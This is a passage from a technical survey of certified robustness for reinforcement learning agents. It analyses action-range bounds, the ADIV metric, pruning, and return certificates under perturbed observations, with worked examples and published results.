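| Hopper (3) | 0.075 | 1.448 | 0.025 | 1.794 | 0.041 | 2.612 | 0.050 |
| InvertedPendulum (1) | 0.3 | 0.992 | 0.787 | 0.992 | 0.787 | 0.992 | 0.787 |
| Reacher (2) | 1.5 | 1.054 | 0.142 | 1.073 | 0.157 | 1.491 | 0.202 |
| Walker2d (6) | 0.05 | 0.821 | 0.050 | 1.570 | 0.131 | 2.484 | 0.169 |

On Hopper, SA-DDPG reduced the average width of the action bounds from 72% of the action range to 1.3%. The comparison favours ordinary DDPG, because Zhang and colleagues computed its bounds with CROWN and SA-DDPG's with the cruder IBP. They describe the ordinary agent's bounds as typically vacuous, though on average these bounds exclude between 28% and 59% of each output's range. The widths vary a lot between outputs, and on Walker2d the widest of the six bounds covers 79% of that joint's range.

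The wide certified ranges for ordinary DDPG could come from a sensitive policy or from loose bounds. The distinction matters little for SA-DDPG on Hopper, where the certified width is 0.025. The true width cannot be negative, so the certified width can exceed it by at most 0.025.

InvertedPendulum is the exception: its width fell only from 0.992 to 0.787. Balancing a pole may require quick corrections, which limits how flat the policy can be. Zhang and colleagues also searched over much smaller regularization weights for this task and Reacher (0.1 to 3) than for the others (30 to 1,000). They note that in SA-PPO, a larger weight gives a tighter certificate but worse performance.

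For SA-PPO they published an upper bound on the KL divergence instead of a range. Since KL is half the squared shift of the mean, measured in standard deviations, the figures are easy to convert. (The last two columns take the square root of twice the average.)

| Robot | KL bound: PPO | KL bound: SA-PPO | Shift in standard deviations: PPO | Shift in standard deviations: SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
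| Hopper | 32.16 | 0.123 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 31.56 | 0.098 | 7.9 | 0.44 |
| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.529 | 1,360 | 2.7 |

A shift of half a standard deviation corresponds to a D of about 0.2. This is much better than ordinary PPO, where the bound allows two distributions that barely overlap, but it is still 20 times too large for the theorem about lost return to rule anything out. A KL bound also depends on how random the policy is. Doubling every standard deviation divides the KL by four without making the mean action any steadier, so converting these figures into torques requires knowing the standard deviations.

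### Small changes that cost a lot of reward

In these experiments, the agents with the narrowest certified ranges did not lose the least reward. SA-DDPG on Hopper has a certified average width of 1.3% of the action range, yet the strongest attack cut its score from 3,128 to 1,202. On InvertedPendulum, the certified range covers 39% of the possible commands, and no attack lowered the score from 1,000.

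SA-PPO follows the same pattern. Its KL bound is almost 30 times larger on Humanoid than on Hopper, but the strongest attack reduced its score by 27% on Humanoid and 67% on Hopper.

One likely reason is that a hopping robot falls easily, so small errors in the same direction over many steps are enough to tip it over. Another is that the published widths are averages, so a few states with wide ranges could cause most of the damage. An attack that pushes the robot off balance may also move it into states where its range is wider than usual.

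The direction of the action change also matters. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that moves the action as far as possible. The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack first learns a Q-function for the fixed policy, then searches for the observation that leads to the lowest-valued action. SA-PPO with the convex relaxation scored 3,704 on Hopper without an attack, 3,443 under MAD and 1,236 under RS. Ordinary PPO scored 4,620, 4,469 and 914 on Walker2d under the same three conditions. An action bound limits how far MAD can move the action, but RS reduced the score far more in both cases.

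MAD is still useful for measuring tightness, because the distance it moves the action limits how loose the certified distance can be. For this, testers would have to record how far the action moved as well as the score.

### The range of a median action

Sun and colleagues bound the actions of S-PPO, their smoothed PPO agent, using the median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues instead of the network's weights. For any perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most ε, the median of each output stays between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy actions at the unperturbed state. Sun and colleagues use σ = 0.2, so at ε = 0.1, ε/σ is 0.5 and the certified range runs from the 31st to the 69th percentile.

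The agent also uses the smoothed policy to collect experience during training, and it updates the network through the median, so the network learns to act well on noisy observations. It draws its training actions from a normal distribution around the median. At test time it uses the median itself, so sampling cannot move the action outside the certified range, as it could with ordinary PPO.

With only 100 copies, the program has to allow for sampling error. Sun and colleagues shift the median's percentile by their Hoeffding correction of 0.122 before applying the noise ratio. For the lower end at ε = 0.1, this gives

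Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5 − 0.122) − 0.5) = Φ(−0.31 − 0.5) = 0.21

and the upper end moves to 0.79 in the same way. If the noisy actions follow a normal distribution, the corrected range is 62% wider than the exact one.

| Budget ε | Exact percentiles | Percentiles after the correction | Extra width for normally distributed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 to 69 | 21 to 79 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 16 to 84 | 9.5 to 90.5 | 31% |
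| 0.3 | 7 to 93 | 3.5 to 96.5 | 21% |

For the car that steers 10 × (3 − d) degrees, the exact range at 2.0 m and ε = 0.1 is 9° to 11°, and the corrected range is 8.4° to 11.6°.

This extra width comes from the sample size, and more copies would remove most of it. With 10,000 copies, it falls from 62% to 6% at ε = 0.1. Using that many copies may be practical for offline certification, since these policy networks are small. On Walker, S-PPO took 9.4 milliseconds per step with 100 copies and 1.9 milliseconds with one.

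The correction is also somewhat uneven. It is meant to give 95% confidence in each limit, but it allows for error in the median rather than in the percentile the program uses. At ε = 0.1, the program takes the 21st smallest of the 100 actions as its lower limit, which is below the true 31st percentile about 99% of the time. At ε = 0.3, it takes the 4th smallest, which is below the true 6.7th percentile only about 91% of the time. Hopper has three joints with two limits each, so the chance that all six limits hold at once is lower still.

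Beyond ε = 0.38, which is 1.89σ, 100 copies can't give any finite range with 95% confidence. Even the smallest action in the sample would lie above the required percentile too often. (This is the same limit as the largest radius that a unanimous vote of 100 copies can certify under the exact binomial bound.)

### Action Divergence

To compare agents with a single number, Sun and colleagues divide the diagonal of the certified box by twice the budget and average the result over states and budgets. They call this Action Divergence (ADIV):

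ADIV = average of ‖upper limits − lower limits‖₂ / (2ε)

They estimate it from 50 episodes, using budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For a policy with one output that responds linearly to its input, ADIV computed from the exact percentiles equals the slope. The car's steering changes by 10° per metre, so its ADIV would be 10. The correction for 100 copies raises this to 13.8.

The published figures compare agents smoothed only at test time with S-PPO agents that use the same training method. WocaR trains a policy to raise an estimate of its worst-case return. ATLA trains a policy against a learned adversary, and PA-ATLA is a later version in which the adversary first picks a direction for the action to move.

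| Training method | Walker: smoothed only at test time | Walker: S-PPO | Hopper: smoothed only at test time | Hopper: S-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.030 | 2.926 | 4.187 | 1.618 |
| SA-PPO with SGLD | 2.221 | 1.401 | 1.375 | 0.656 |
| RADIAL | 7.964 | 8.665 | 2.766 | 2.305 |
| WocaR | 2.431 | 1.125 | 1.466 | 0.778 |
| ATLA | 6.062 | 4.218 | 16.994 | 8.964 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.595 | 3.899 | 11.165 | 8.432 |

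Training with smoothing lowered ADIV in every one of the 12 pairs except RADIAL on Walker. SA-PPO and WocaR directly penalize sensitivity to the observation, and their S-PPO versions have the lowest ADIV on both robots.

### ADIV as a share of the action space

Whether an ADIV of 5 is good depends on how far the joints can move. Multiplying the ADIV by 2ε gives the diagonal of the certified box, which can be compared with the diagonal of the whole action space. If every command lies between −1 and 1, as in the DDPG experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the action space's diagonal is 2√3 ≈ 3.46 for Hopper's three joints and 2√6 ≈ 4.90 for Walker's six.

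| Agent | ADIV | Diagonal of the certified box at ε = 0.1 | Share of the action space's diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, S-PPO with WocaR | 1.125 | 0.23 | 4.6% |
| Walker, ordinary PPO smoothed at test time | 5.030 | 1.01 | 21% |
| Hopper, S-PPO with SGLD | 0.656 | 0.13 | 3.8% |
| Hopper, ATLA smoothed at test time | 16.994 | 3.40 | 98% |

The best bounds are quite informative, since they confine each joint to about a twentieth of its range. The bound for the ATLA agent on Hopper looks almost vacuous.

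If the actions had stayed between −1 and 1, the certified diagonal could not have exceeded 3.46, and ADIV would have been at most 17.3 at ε = 0.1, 8.7 at 0.2 and 5.8 at 0.3, an average of 10.6. The published values for ATLA (16.994) and PA-ATLA (11.165) are both higher than that average, so they must include outputs outside these limits. Sun and colleagues most probably measured the network's raw outputs, before any clipping to the allowed range.

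Clipping can make a wide raw range harmless. Suppose a joint's raw output can lie anywhere from 1.5 to 4.9, a range 3.4 wide. After clipping to [−1, 1], the joint always receives the command 1, so the action provably doesn't change. A range of the same width from −1.7 to 1.7 becomes −1 to 1, which is vacuous because it covers every allowed action. Clipping never reverses the order of two numbers, so developers can get a valid bound on the clipped action by clipping both ends of the certified range. Computing ADIV after clipping would settle whether the ATLA agent is as unstable as its figure suggests.

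### ADIV at different budgets

Averaging the ratio over three budgets makes sense only if it is about the same at each. Sun and colleagues report that the certified diagonal grows in proportion to ε, which leaves the ratio almost unchanged. This is strictly true for normally distributed actions and exact percentiles. But the correction for 100 copies adds the same width at every budget, so the diagonal is no longer proportional to ε. The ratio falls by about a quarter, from 1.62 times its exact value at ε = 0.1 to 1.21 times at ε = 0.3.

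A quarter is small compared with the 26-fold difference between the best and worst Hopper agents, so it doesn't change the ranking of most agents. It does affect the conversion to widths, because under the same assumption the ratio at ε = 0.1 is 18% above the published average. The ATLA agent's box on Hopper would then have a diagonal of 4.0, which is longer than the diagonal of the whole action space, and the figure for ordinary PPO on Walker would rise from 21% to 24%.

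For other policies, the certified width is even further from proportional to the budget. The car that swerves 20° left on half its noisy copies and 20° right on the rest has a certified range 40° wide at every budget, so its ratio at ε = 0.3 is a third of its ratio at 0.1. Clipping actions also makes the ratio fall once the range has reached the limits. The ratio can rise with ε if a policy is steady for most observations but reacts strongly to a few unusual ones, because the range at a larger budget includes more of those extreme actions. Publishing the width at each budget would avoid the problem.

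ADIV is also a poor guide to how much reward an attack can take. Sun and colleagues point out that the two S-PPO agents with the lowest values are more robust under attack than the others, and on Walker the difference is large. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075, the strongest of four attacks left these two with scores of 3,867 and 4,026, while no other S-PPO agent kept more than 2,170. On Hopper the order is different:

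| S-PPO version on Hopper | ADIV | Undisturbed score | Score under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 0.656 | 2,894 | 1,523 |
| WocaR | 0.778 | 2,335 | 1,053 |
| Ordinary | 1.618 | 3,583 | 995 |
| RADIAL | 2.305 | 3,756 | 1,212 |
| PA-ATLA | 8.432 | 3,737 | 1,655 |
| ATLA | 8.964 | 3,770 | 1,752 |

The agent with the highest ADIV has the best score both with and without an attack. The attacks may have missed its weaknesses, but that wouldn't affect the scores without an attack, which are lowest for the two steadiest agents. Some of their steadiness may come from reacting too little to what they observe.

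### Pruning a policy network

Developers often prune a network, which means setting some of its weights to zero, to make it smaller and faster. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that this also tightens a certificate. Their bound comes from a Lipschitz constant. For a PPO policy with mean μ and activations that have a slope of at most 1, such as ReLU, it implies a ball around the undisturbed mean action:

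‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖₂ ≤ L̃ε

L̃ = product over the layers of min{‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁‖W‖_∞)}

‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights, and ‖W‖_∞ is the largest row sum. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so it can't increase L̃. The ball holds for ℓ2 perturbations. An ℓ∞ budget on d inputs needs an extra factor of √d, which is 3.3 for Hopper's 11 state variables.

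Pruning can make a policy more sensitive even while its bound improves, so what Pedley and colleagues prove is weaker than their conclusion that pruning never makes a policy less robust. For example, take the two-neuron policy a = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) at s = 0.25, with a budget of 0.25. Its action stays at 1 because changes in the two neurons cancel. Pruning the weight on the second neuron leaves a = ReLU(s + 1), whose action can be anything from 1 to 1.5, even though the bound L̃ falls from 2 to 1.41.

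Pruning can also increase the largest factor by which a single layer stretches a vector. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every vector by a factor of 1.41. Changing the −1 to 0 raises the largest factor to 1.62, even though ‖W‖_F falls from 2 to 1.73. Using the largest factor would give a tighter bound, but the proof needs cruder norms such as ‖W‖_F because pruning cannot increase them.

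From the limit on the mean action, Pedley and colleagues derive a limit on lost return, using the same constant α as the theorem of Zhang and colleagues:

V − Ṽ ≤ α c L̃ ε, with c = 1/√(2πλ)

where λ is the smallest variance of any output. With γ = 0.99, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a budget of 0.075, this bound excludes something only if L̃ is below about 0.17. Trained networks normally have far larger values. A typical orthogonal 64 × 64 matrix stretches nothing, and yet it contributes a factor of about 7. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and offer a sharper one that depends on which states the agent visits, but pruning is not guaranteed to improve that version.

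The theorem also applies only to fixed weights. If training continues after a pruning step, the remaining weights can grow and raise L̃ again.

Pruning can also reduce performance, and a further theorem accounts for this loss. Under attack, a pruned policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy by no more than the sum of three terms: the unpruned policy's shortfall without an attack, the performance lost by removing weights, and α c L̃ ε for the pruned network. As developers remove more weights, the limit on performance loss tends to grow and the last term shrinks. If they remove every weight, L̃ is 0 and the policy ignores its observations.

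The useful range lies in between and has to be found by experiment. Pedley and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, pruning them during training and also using the SA-PPO regularizer. They report up to 25% higher certified robustness while the agents kept at least 95% of their undisturbed score. Removing weights lowers L̃ automatically, so the small loss of score is the more informative result.

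## Certifying the return of an episode without a model of the environment

Action certificates guarantee the score of an episode only if they cover every step. Suppose the car drives for 100 steps and every command is certified except the one at step 40. If the adversary changes that command, the certificates for steps 41 to 100 no longer apply, because the car is not in the positions they cover. The certification rate is 99%, but only the score from the first 39 steps is guaranteed.

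Continuous actions cause the same difficulty more gradually. Suppose the car moves 1 m per step, and a certificate limits the change in its heading to 1° at every position on its normal path. After one step the car may be 1.7 cm off that path. The certificate for the second step applies only if the car is on the path and just the reading is wrong, but now its true position is off too. Following the car any further requires a model of the environment to predict where each action takes it. Without a model, researchers have tried general theorems, exhaustive play in a simulator, and adding random noise to whole episodes.

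### Limits based on how much the actions change

Zhang and colleagues' theorem bounds how much return an agent can lose, but at a discount factor of 0.99, the bound rules out no possible loss once D, the largest change in the policy's action distribution, exceeds about 0.01. A simple example shows that a better proof would not tighten the bound much.

Suppose the car earns 1 point for every step on the road and loses 1 point for every step after it slides into a ditch, where it stays. Without an adversary, it never makes a mistake, so its discounted return is 100. An adversary can raise the chance of a command that sends the car into the ditch from 0 to 1% at each step, so D is 0.01. The car now slides at the 100th step on average, and because of the discount its expected return is −0.5. It loses 100.5 points, while the theorem allows a loss of 198. Any valid theorem that uses only D, the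 discount and the largest reward must allow a loss of at least 100.5 here, so it could at best cut the limit by about half. With D at 0.1, the car would lose 183 of a possible 200 points.

Most tasks are more forgiving than this one, but D contains no information about how forgiving a task is. For an agent that always takes the action it rates highest, the theorem gives a guarantee only if no action can change in any state, and the return is then safe even without the theorem.

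Zhang and colleagues proved their results for an adversary whose false observation depends only on the current state, and left adversaries with memory to future work. When the adversary gets a fresh budget at every step, memory doesn't help it. The agent's policy is fixed and reacts only to the current observation, so the adversary faces an ordinary decision process, in which the best choice depends only on the current state. When a single budget covers the whole episode, the adversary also has to track how much of it is left.

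### Playing out every possible action

If an agent has only a few actions and its simulator can return to earlier states, a program can play out every path the adversary might cause. The difficulty is that n uncertified steps with m possible actions at each give mⁿ paths. Twenty steps with three actions each give about 3.5 billion. The convex-trained SA-DQN agent had a certification rate of 0.475 on RoadRunner, which means about 525 uncertified steps in every 1,000. Two possible actions at each of those steps would give about 10^158 paths.

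Wu and colleagues developed a tree search, CROP-LoRE, that avoids much of this work. It uses the certified radii of a smoothed DQN agent, including the larger radii within which the agent can choose only among its k best actions. In a two-step game, for example, the undisturbed agent might score 10, with a certified radius of 0.02 for its first action and 0.05 for its second. Changing only the second action gives a score of 4. Changing the first action leads to a new state, where the best action has a radius of 0.03 and gives a score of 7, and the other action gives 2.

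| Budget per step | Scores the adversary might force | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 10, 7 | 7 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 10, 7, 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 or more | 10, 7, 4, 2 | 2 |

The guarantee falls to 2 at a budget of 0.03, although the second action of the undisturbed episode is safe up to 0.05. The drop comes from a state that the agent reaches only after an attack.

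The program starts with a budget of zero and plays the episode. At each state it computes the smallest budget at which each alternative action becomes possible, and stores the alternatives that are not yet possible in a queue, smallest budget first. It raises the budget to the first value in the queue, plays out the new branch with all its alternatives, and records the lowest score so far. The sets of possible actions do not change between neighbouring values, so one search covers every budget up to the one at which it stops.

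To reduce computation, the program stores results for states it has already explored. If rewards can't be negative, it also abandons a branch once its score reaches the lowest total found so far, because playing on can't lower the minimum. Wu and colleagues met this condition by changing the scoring so that there was no penalty for losing a ball.

The search can still take exponentially long. Smoothing one state with 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds, and the longest searches ran for four to five days, long enough to smooth roughly 40,000 to 200,000 states. A full tree of that size covers only about 16 two-way choices in a row. The search was therefore limited to 200 steps on Atari games and to 10 steps on Cartpole and the motorway task.

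On Freeway, the convex-trained SA-DQN had a guaranteed score of 3 at a per-step ℓ2 budget of 0.001 with a noise level σ of 0.005, but 1 with much larger noise. RADIAL had a guaranteed score of 2 at a budget of 1.2 with σ = 0.75, and 1 with σ = 1. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 1.2 is about three times the ℓ2 size of a change that moves each of 10,000 pixels by 1/255. On Pong, the search gave a score above zero only for small budgets and little noise.

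Each result applies to one starting state and one fixed sequence of the game's random events, so a different start requires a new search. If the adversary can act at every state, the stated confidence of (1 − α)^N is practically zero for searches of this size. For 95% confidence over 200,000 states, α at each state would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.00000025. With 10,000 copies, this would raise the Hoeffding correction only from 1.2% to 2.8% of the range of Q-values.

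A larger correction adds branches, because the program treats every rival action it cannot rule out after the correction as possible at any budget, even zero. A game with many near-ties between actions therefore produces a large tree even without an attack.

Oikarinen and colleagues, who developed RADIAL, proposed the greedy worst-case reward, a measure that takes much less computation. At each step, the program uses bounds on the Q-values to find the actions that the adversary might be able to force, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value. It repeats this until the episode ends, so it runs one episode instead of mⁿ. The researchers argue that a high action certification rate need not mean a high reward. For example, even if 99% of the car's commands are certified, it could still end up in the ditch if the one uncertified command is the one that keeps it out.

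The greedy figure is an estimate that can be too high or too low, so it is neither a certificate nor the result of a real attack. It can be too high if the action with the lowest Q-value costs a point at once, while a harmless-looking alternative leads to a crash ten steps later. It can also be too low, because loose bounds may include actions that no perturbation within the budget can cause.

### Smoothing a whole episode

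Randomized smoothing can treat an entire episode as one function that takes the changes to the observations at all H steps and outputs the return. If the adversary can change each observation by up to ε in ℓ2 norm, the combined change has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√H. The formulas for a single smoothed output then apply, with ε√H in place of ε.

Wu and colleagues used this idea in their method CROP-GRE. The agent adds one draw of noise to each observation and acts on the result, so it runs its network only once per step. To certify it, a program plays m episodes this way and records their returns. The guarantee covers this policy. Even with the same network, the tree search certifies a different policy, which averages Q-values over thousands of noisy copies of each observation.

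The expectation bound subtracts a fixed penalty from the average return:

guaranteed expected return = average return − (Jmax − Jmin) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ

Jmax and Jmin are the highest and lowest returns possible in the game. Over 500 steps, the penalty equals the full range, Jmax − Jmin, once ε reaches 0.056σ. Wu and colleagues themselves call this bound too loose for practical use.

Much of the looseness is avoidable. Suppose the car tries to complete three laps. With noise but no attack, it completes at least one lap with probability 0.99, at least two with probability 0.90 and all three with probability 0.50. The expected number of laps is the sum of these, 2.39. Let the adversary's total budget ε√H equal σ. The expectation bound gives 2.39 − 3 × 0.80, which is about zero. Applying the conversion through Φ to the average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives 1.30 laps. Applying it to each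 probability separately gives

Φ(2.33 − 1) + Φ(1.28 − 1) + Φ(0 − 1) = 0.91 + 0.61 + 0.16 = 1.68 laps

This last calculation uses the most information because it accounts for how often the car reaches each number of laps. Kumar and colleagues also certify the probability of reaching a given return.

Wu and colleagues' percentile bound avoids Jmax and Jmin too. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the undisturbed percentile

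p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

For the median, p is 0.5. If ε√H equals σ, p′ is 0.16, so the median return under disturbance is guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of the undisturbed returns. The bound is always a return that the agent obtained in one of the sampled episodes. It is much tighter than the expectation bound in all the experiments, but it guarantees that return in only half of the episodes. A guarantee for 95% of episodes at the same budget would have to use the 0.4th percentile of the undisturbed returns, since Φ(−1.64 − 1) is about 0.004.

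Such low percentiles are hard to estimate. Even the lowest of m returns can serve as a bound with 95% confidence only if m is large enough that at least one episode very probably falls below p′. The table shows how many episodes are needed to guarantee a median, with budgets for an episode of 500 steps.

| Total budget ε√H | Budget per step | Percentile needed (p′) | Fewest episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
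| 1σ | 0.045σ | 16% | 18 |
| 2σ | 0.089σ | 2.3% | 131 |
| 3σ | 0.134σ | 0.13% | about 2,200 |
| 4σ | 0.179σ | 0.003% | about 95,000 |
| 5σ | 0.224σ | 0.00003% | about 10 million |

Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, which took no more than three hours in most experiments. With that many samples, the percentile bound gives no guarantee for a total budget above 3.43σ, or 0.153σ per step. With σ = 0.75 and episodes of 200 steps, the limit would be 0.18 per step, while the tree search guaranteed that RADIAL would score at least two points on Freeway at a budget of 1.2 per step. The tree search can certify larger budgets because it checks what the agent would do at each state, whereas the percentile bound must hold for every policy and environment that produce the same returns.

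### Adversaries that react to the noise

A car reaches a fork in the road, where noise sends it left or right with equal probability. On the left road it crashes if the next noisy reading is more than 2σ too high, and on the right road if it is more than 2σ too low. Without an attack, the car crashes 2.3% of the time. An adversary has a budget of 2σ for the whole episode. If it must choose how to shift the readings in advance, it has to guess which road the car will take. It can use part of its budget to influence the turn, but even its best plan makes the car crash only 34% of the time. If it can wait until the car has turned, it can shift the next reading by the full 2σ in the harmful direction, and the car crashes 50% of the time.

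The usual proof for smoothing covers only an adversary that fixes its perturbations in advance, because it compares noise around two fixed points, the original sequence of observations and the perturbed one. If later perturbations depend on earlier noise, the perturbed sequence isn't fixed. Wu and colleagues therefore say that their expectation and percentile bounds can't be applied against an adaptive attacker. The guarantee from their tree search still holds, because the radius at each state covers every perturbation within it, however the adversary chooses the perturbation.

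Kumar and colleagues closed this gap with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first replace an adversary that makes random choices with one that doesn't. This is enough because at least one sequence of those choices hurts the agent at least as much as the average does. They then compare any such adversary with a simple one that spends its whole budget on a single component of the first observation. If the undisturbed agent reaches some return with a given probability, no adaptive adversary can lower that probability further than the simple adversary could in the environment where it does the most damage.

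A short calculation shows why reacting doesn't lower the bound. Take one particular run of noisy observations, and let zₜ be the difference between the noisy observation and the true state at step t. The run's probability density under attack, divided by its density without an attack, is

exp(Σ δₜ·zₜ/σ² − Σ ‖δₜ‖²/(2σ²))

where δₜ is the perturbation at step t. The environment's own probabilities cancel, because it responds to the agent's actions in the same way in both cases. Without an attack, zₜ is pure noise. Given everything that has happened before step t, δₜ is fixed and the term δₜ·zₜ/σ² follows a normal distribution with variance ‖δₜ‖²/σ². The adversary decides from step to step how to divide the variance, but the total is always B²/σ², where B is its budget for the episode. (An adversary with budget left over can waste it after the episode has ended.) The whole sum therefore follows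 the same normal distribution for every strategy, and the Neyman–Pearson argument depends only on that distribution. If the undisturbed agent reaches a return of r with probability p, then under any attack

probability of reaching r ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

At the fork, p is 0.977 and B/σ is 2, so the bound guarantees that the car survives with probability at least 0.5. The reacting adversary lowers that probability to exactly 0.5.

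This is the formula that Wu and colleagues use, with B = ε√H. Their percentile bound therefore holds against an adversary that reacts to past noise, even though their proof doesn't show it. Their expectation bound also holds, since it is looser. The adversary must still be unable to predict the noise the agent is about to draw.

Kumar and colleagues prove that their bound is tight. A game decided by the first action is enough to show this, because the adversary loses nothing by using its whole budget at once. A per-step budget rules that out, but the factor √H is still exactly right in some tasks. Suppose the error in each reading moves the car sideways by the same amount, and the car fails if it drifts too far in one direction. Over H steps, random noise produces a typical drift of σ√H, because most of it cancels, while a constant error of ε produces a drift of εH. The second drift is ε√H/σ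 times the first, as in the formula. In other tasks, such as Pong, the factor can be far too pessimistic, and we can't tell from the sampled returns which kind of task it is.

### Other norms and risk-averse scores

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* introduces ReCePS, a method that bounds the expected return without using thresholds. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method finds the lowest expected return among all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the undisturbed one. This set includes every distribution the adversary can cause and many it can't, but it is convex and therefore easy to search. With suitable measures of distance, the method also covers ℓ1 and ℓ0 perturbations, the latter of which limit how many components of the observation can change.

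For ℓ2 perturbations, such a method can gain only a limited amount. The adversary's worst case for three laps is also its worst case for two laps and for one, because it always reduces the probability of the best episodes first. All the threshold bounds can therefore hold with equality in a single environment. In the three-lap example, no method that knows only the undisturbed returns can guarantee more than 1.68 laps. The higher ℓ2 bounds reported for ReCePS must therefore come from losing less to finite samples or to a limited number of thresholds.

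Li and colleagues extended ReCePS to a risk-averse score, which gives more weight to bad episodes. Their proof assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, which reduces the distance between two distributions of whole episodes to the distance between two normal distributions. They justify this by noting that an early error affects everything that follows, but that alone doesn't show that the guarantee holds against later attacks. The calculation with density ratios does, because it gives the same distance for an adversary that spreads the same ℓ2 budget over the episode and reacts to noise. The guarantee also covers an ℓ1 budget, since the ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 length. For ℓp norms with p > 2, the assumption matters, because an adversary can gain ℓ2 length by spreading its perturbation over many steps. The experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2.

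For ℓ1, they bound the total variation distance by 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. With ε = σ this is 0.38, so the program computes the guarantee for an adversary that can turn 38% of all episodes from the best outcome into the worst. In the example, that guarantees only 1.24 laps. The ℓ2 bound of 1.68 laps also holds for every ℓ1 perturbation of the same size, so it is the better certificate here even for an ℓ1 budget.

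Threshold bounds can also produce risk-averse certificates directly. The three guaranteed probabilities, 0.91, 0.61 and 0.16, define a worst-case distribution of laps. Any score that rises with the return is at least its value for this distribution. With a risk parameter β of −1, for example, the car's risk-averse score is 2.10 without an attack and at least 1.31 with one.

Li and colleagues compute their bound in two stages. They first use a small sample of episodes to choose two numbers that the bound depends on, then use a larger sample to calculate the bound at 99% confidence. Every allowed choice of the two numbers gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a looser one.

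They trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion on Lunar Lander, Cartpole and a machine-replacement problem. On Lunar Lander, with a risk-neutral score (the ordinary expected return), the guarantee improved as the training parameter went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The other tasks showed a similar rise and fall. Training for caution can therefore improve the guarantee even when the certified score is risk-neutral.

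The machine-replacement problem suggests a reason. A machine's wear is measured in ten levels, and the agent either lets the machine run or repairs it. A repair costs 2, but if the machine has reached the last level, the cost is 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. If a false reading then makes the machine look less worn than it is, the agent still has time to repair it before it fails. With too much risk aversion, the agent repairs machines that are almost new, and the extra repairs cost more than they save.

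Li and colleagues found that risk-averse training had its largest advantage at large budgets, but their Lunar Lander results at those budgets are hard to interpret. They used a noise level of σ = 0.05 and ℓ2 budgets of up to 1, or 20σ. At half that budget, an outcome that happens once in a billion undisturbed episodes could become almost certain under attack. Any valid bound at 10σ therefore depends on episodes too rare to appear in a sample, or on an assumed lowest return. The machine-replacement results are easier to trust because they used a noise level of 0.5.

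### Return bounds for S-DQN and S-PPO

Sun and colleagues apply the percentile bound to their smoothed agents, S-DQN and S-PPO, and report much higher guaranteed returns than for earlier smoothed agents. They state the bound for a fixed sequence of perturbations, but Kumar and colleagues' result extends it to adversaries that adapt during the episode.

Part of the improvement comes from better play under noise. A guaranteed median can't exceed the agent's median on noisy observations without an attack. On the Atari scale where an undisturbed ordinary DQN scores 1.00, a RADIAL agent smoothed only at test time scored 0.31, while S-DQN with a RADIAL base scored 0.93. Even a perfectly tight bound would therefore be low for the first agent.

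S-DQN reaches that score by voting over 100 noisy copies of the observation at each step. The return bound applies to an agent that acts on a single noisy copy, so it doesn't cover the voting agent, even though voting probably makes the agent steadier.

Long episodes make the bound very demanding. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.05 on RoadRunner. An episode of 2,500 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.004 per step has a total budget of 0.004 × √2,500 = 0.2, or 4σ. Guaranteeing the median return then requires the 0.00003 quantile of the undisturbed returns. If the program also corrects the median for a sample of 1,000 episodes, as Sun and colleagues correct their action bounds, the quantile drops to about 0.00002.

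A sample of 1,000 episodes is too small to bound such a percentile with 95% confidence. The lowest of the 1,000 returns has only about a 3% chance of being at or below the 0.00003 quantile, so using it as the bound would give only about 3% confidence. A valid bound at this budget requires about 95,000 episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the largest budget that allows any valid guarantee for the median is 0.0028 per step.

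With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.004 allows a change of one grey level out of 255 in a single pixel. The budget covers the whole image, so an adversary that spread its change over more pixels would have to change each one by less. For the best S-DQN agent on RoadRunner, the average certified radius for a single action was 0.0576, about 20 times the largest budget at which a return could be guaranteed from 1,000 episodes.

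The return certificate can cover somewhat larger perturbations for simulated robots, because their episodes are shorter and they tolerate more noise. With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 sampled episodes of 1,000 steps each, it can certify an ℓ2 budget of at most 0.017 per step. Hopper has 11 state variables, so the ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 that Sun and colleagues used in their attacks allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.25. The certificate can cover at most 7% of that length.

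Sampling 95,000 episodes instead of 1,000 raises the largest certifiable budget by only 45%. Doubling σ doubles the budget, if the agent can still play with that much noise. Certifying only a quarter of the episode also doubles it, so a short critical stretch, such as the approach to a junction, is a more realistic target than a whole drive.

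## Certifying behaviour with a model of the environment

A model of the environment is a function that gives the next state from the current state and action. With a model, a program can compute a set that contains every possible next state for a whole range of states and actions, then repeat the computation from that set. The sum of the lowest possible rewards at each step is a guaranteed minimum return. This method works for continuous actions and needs no noise in the policy, unlike the return bounds from smoothing.

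### How the bound widens from step to step

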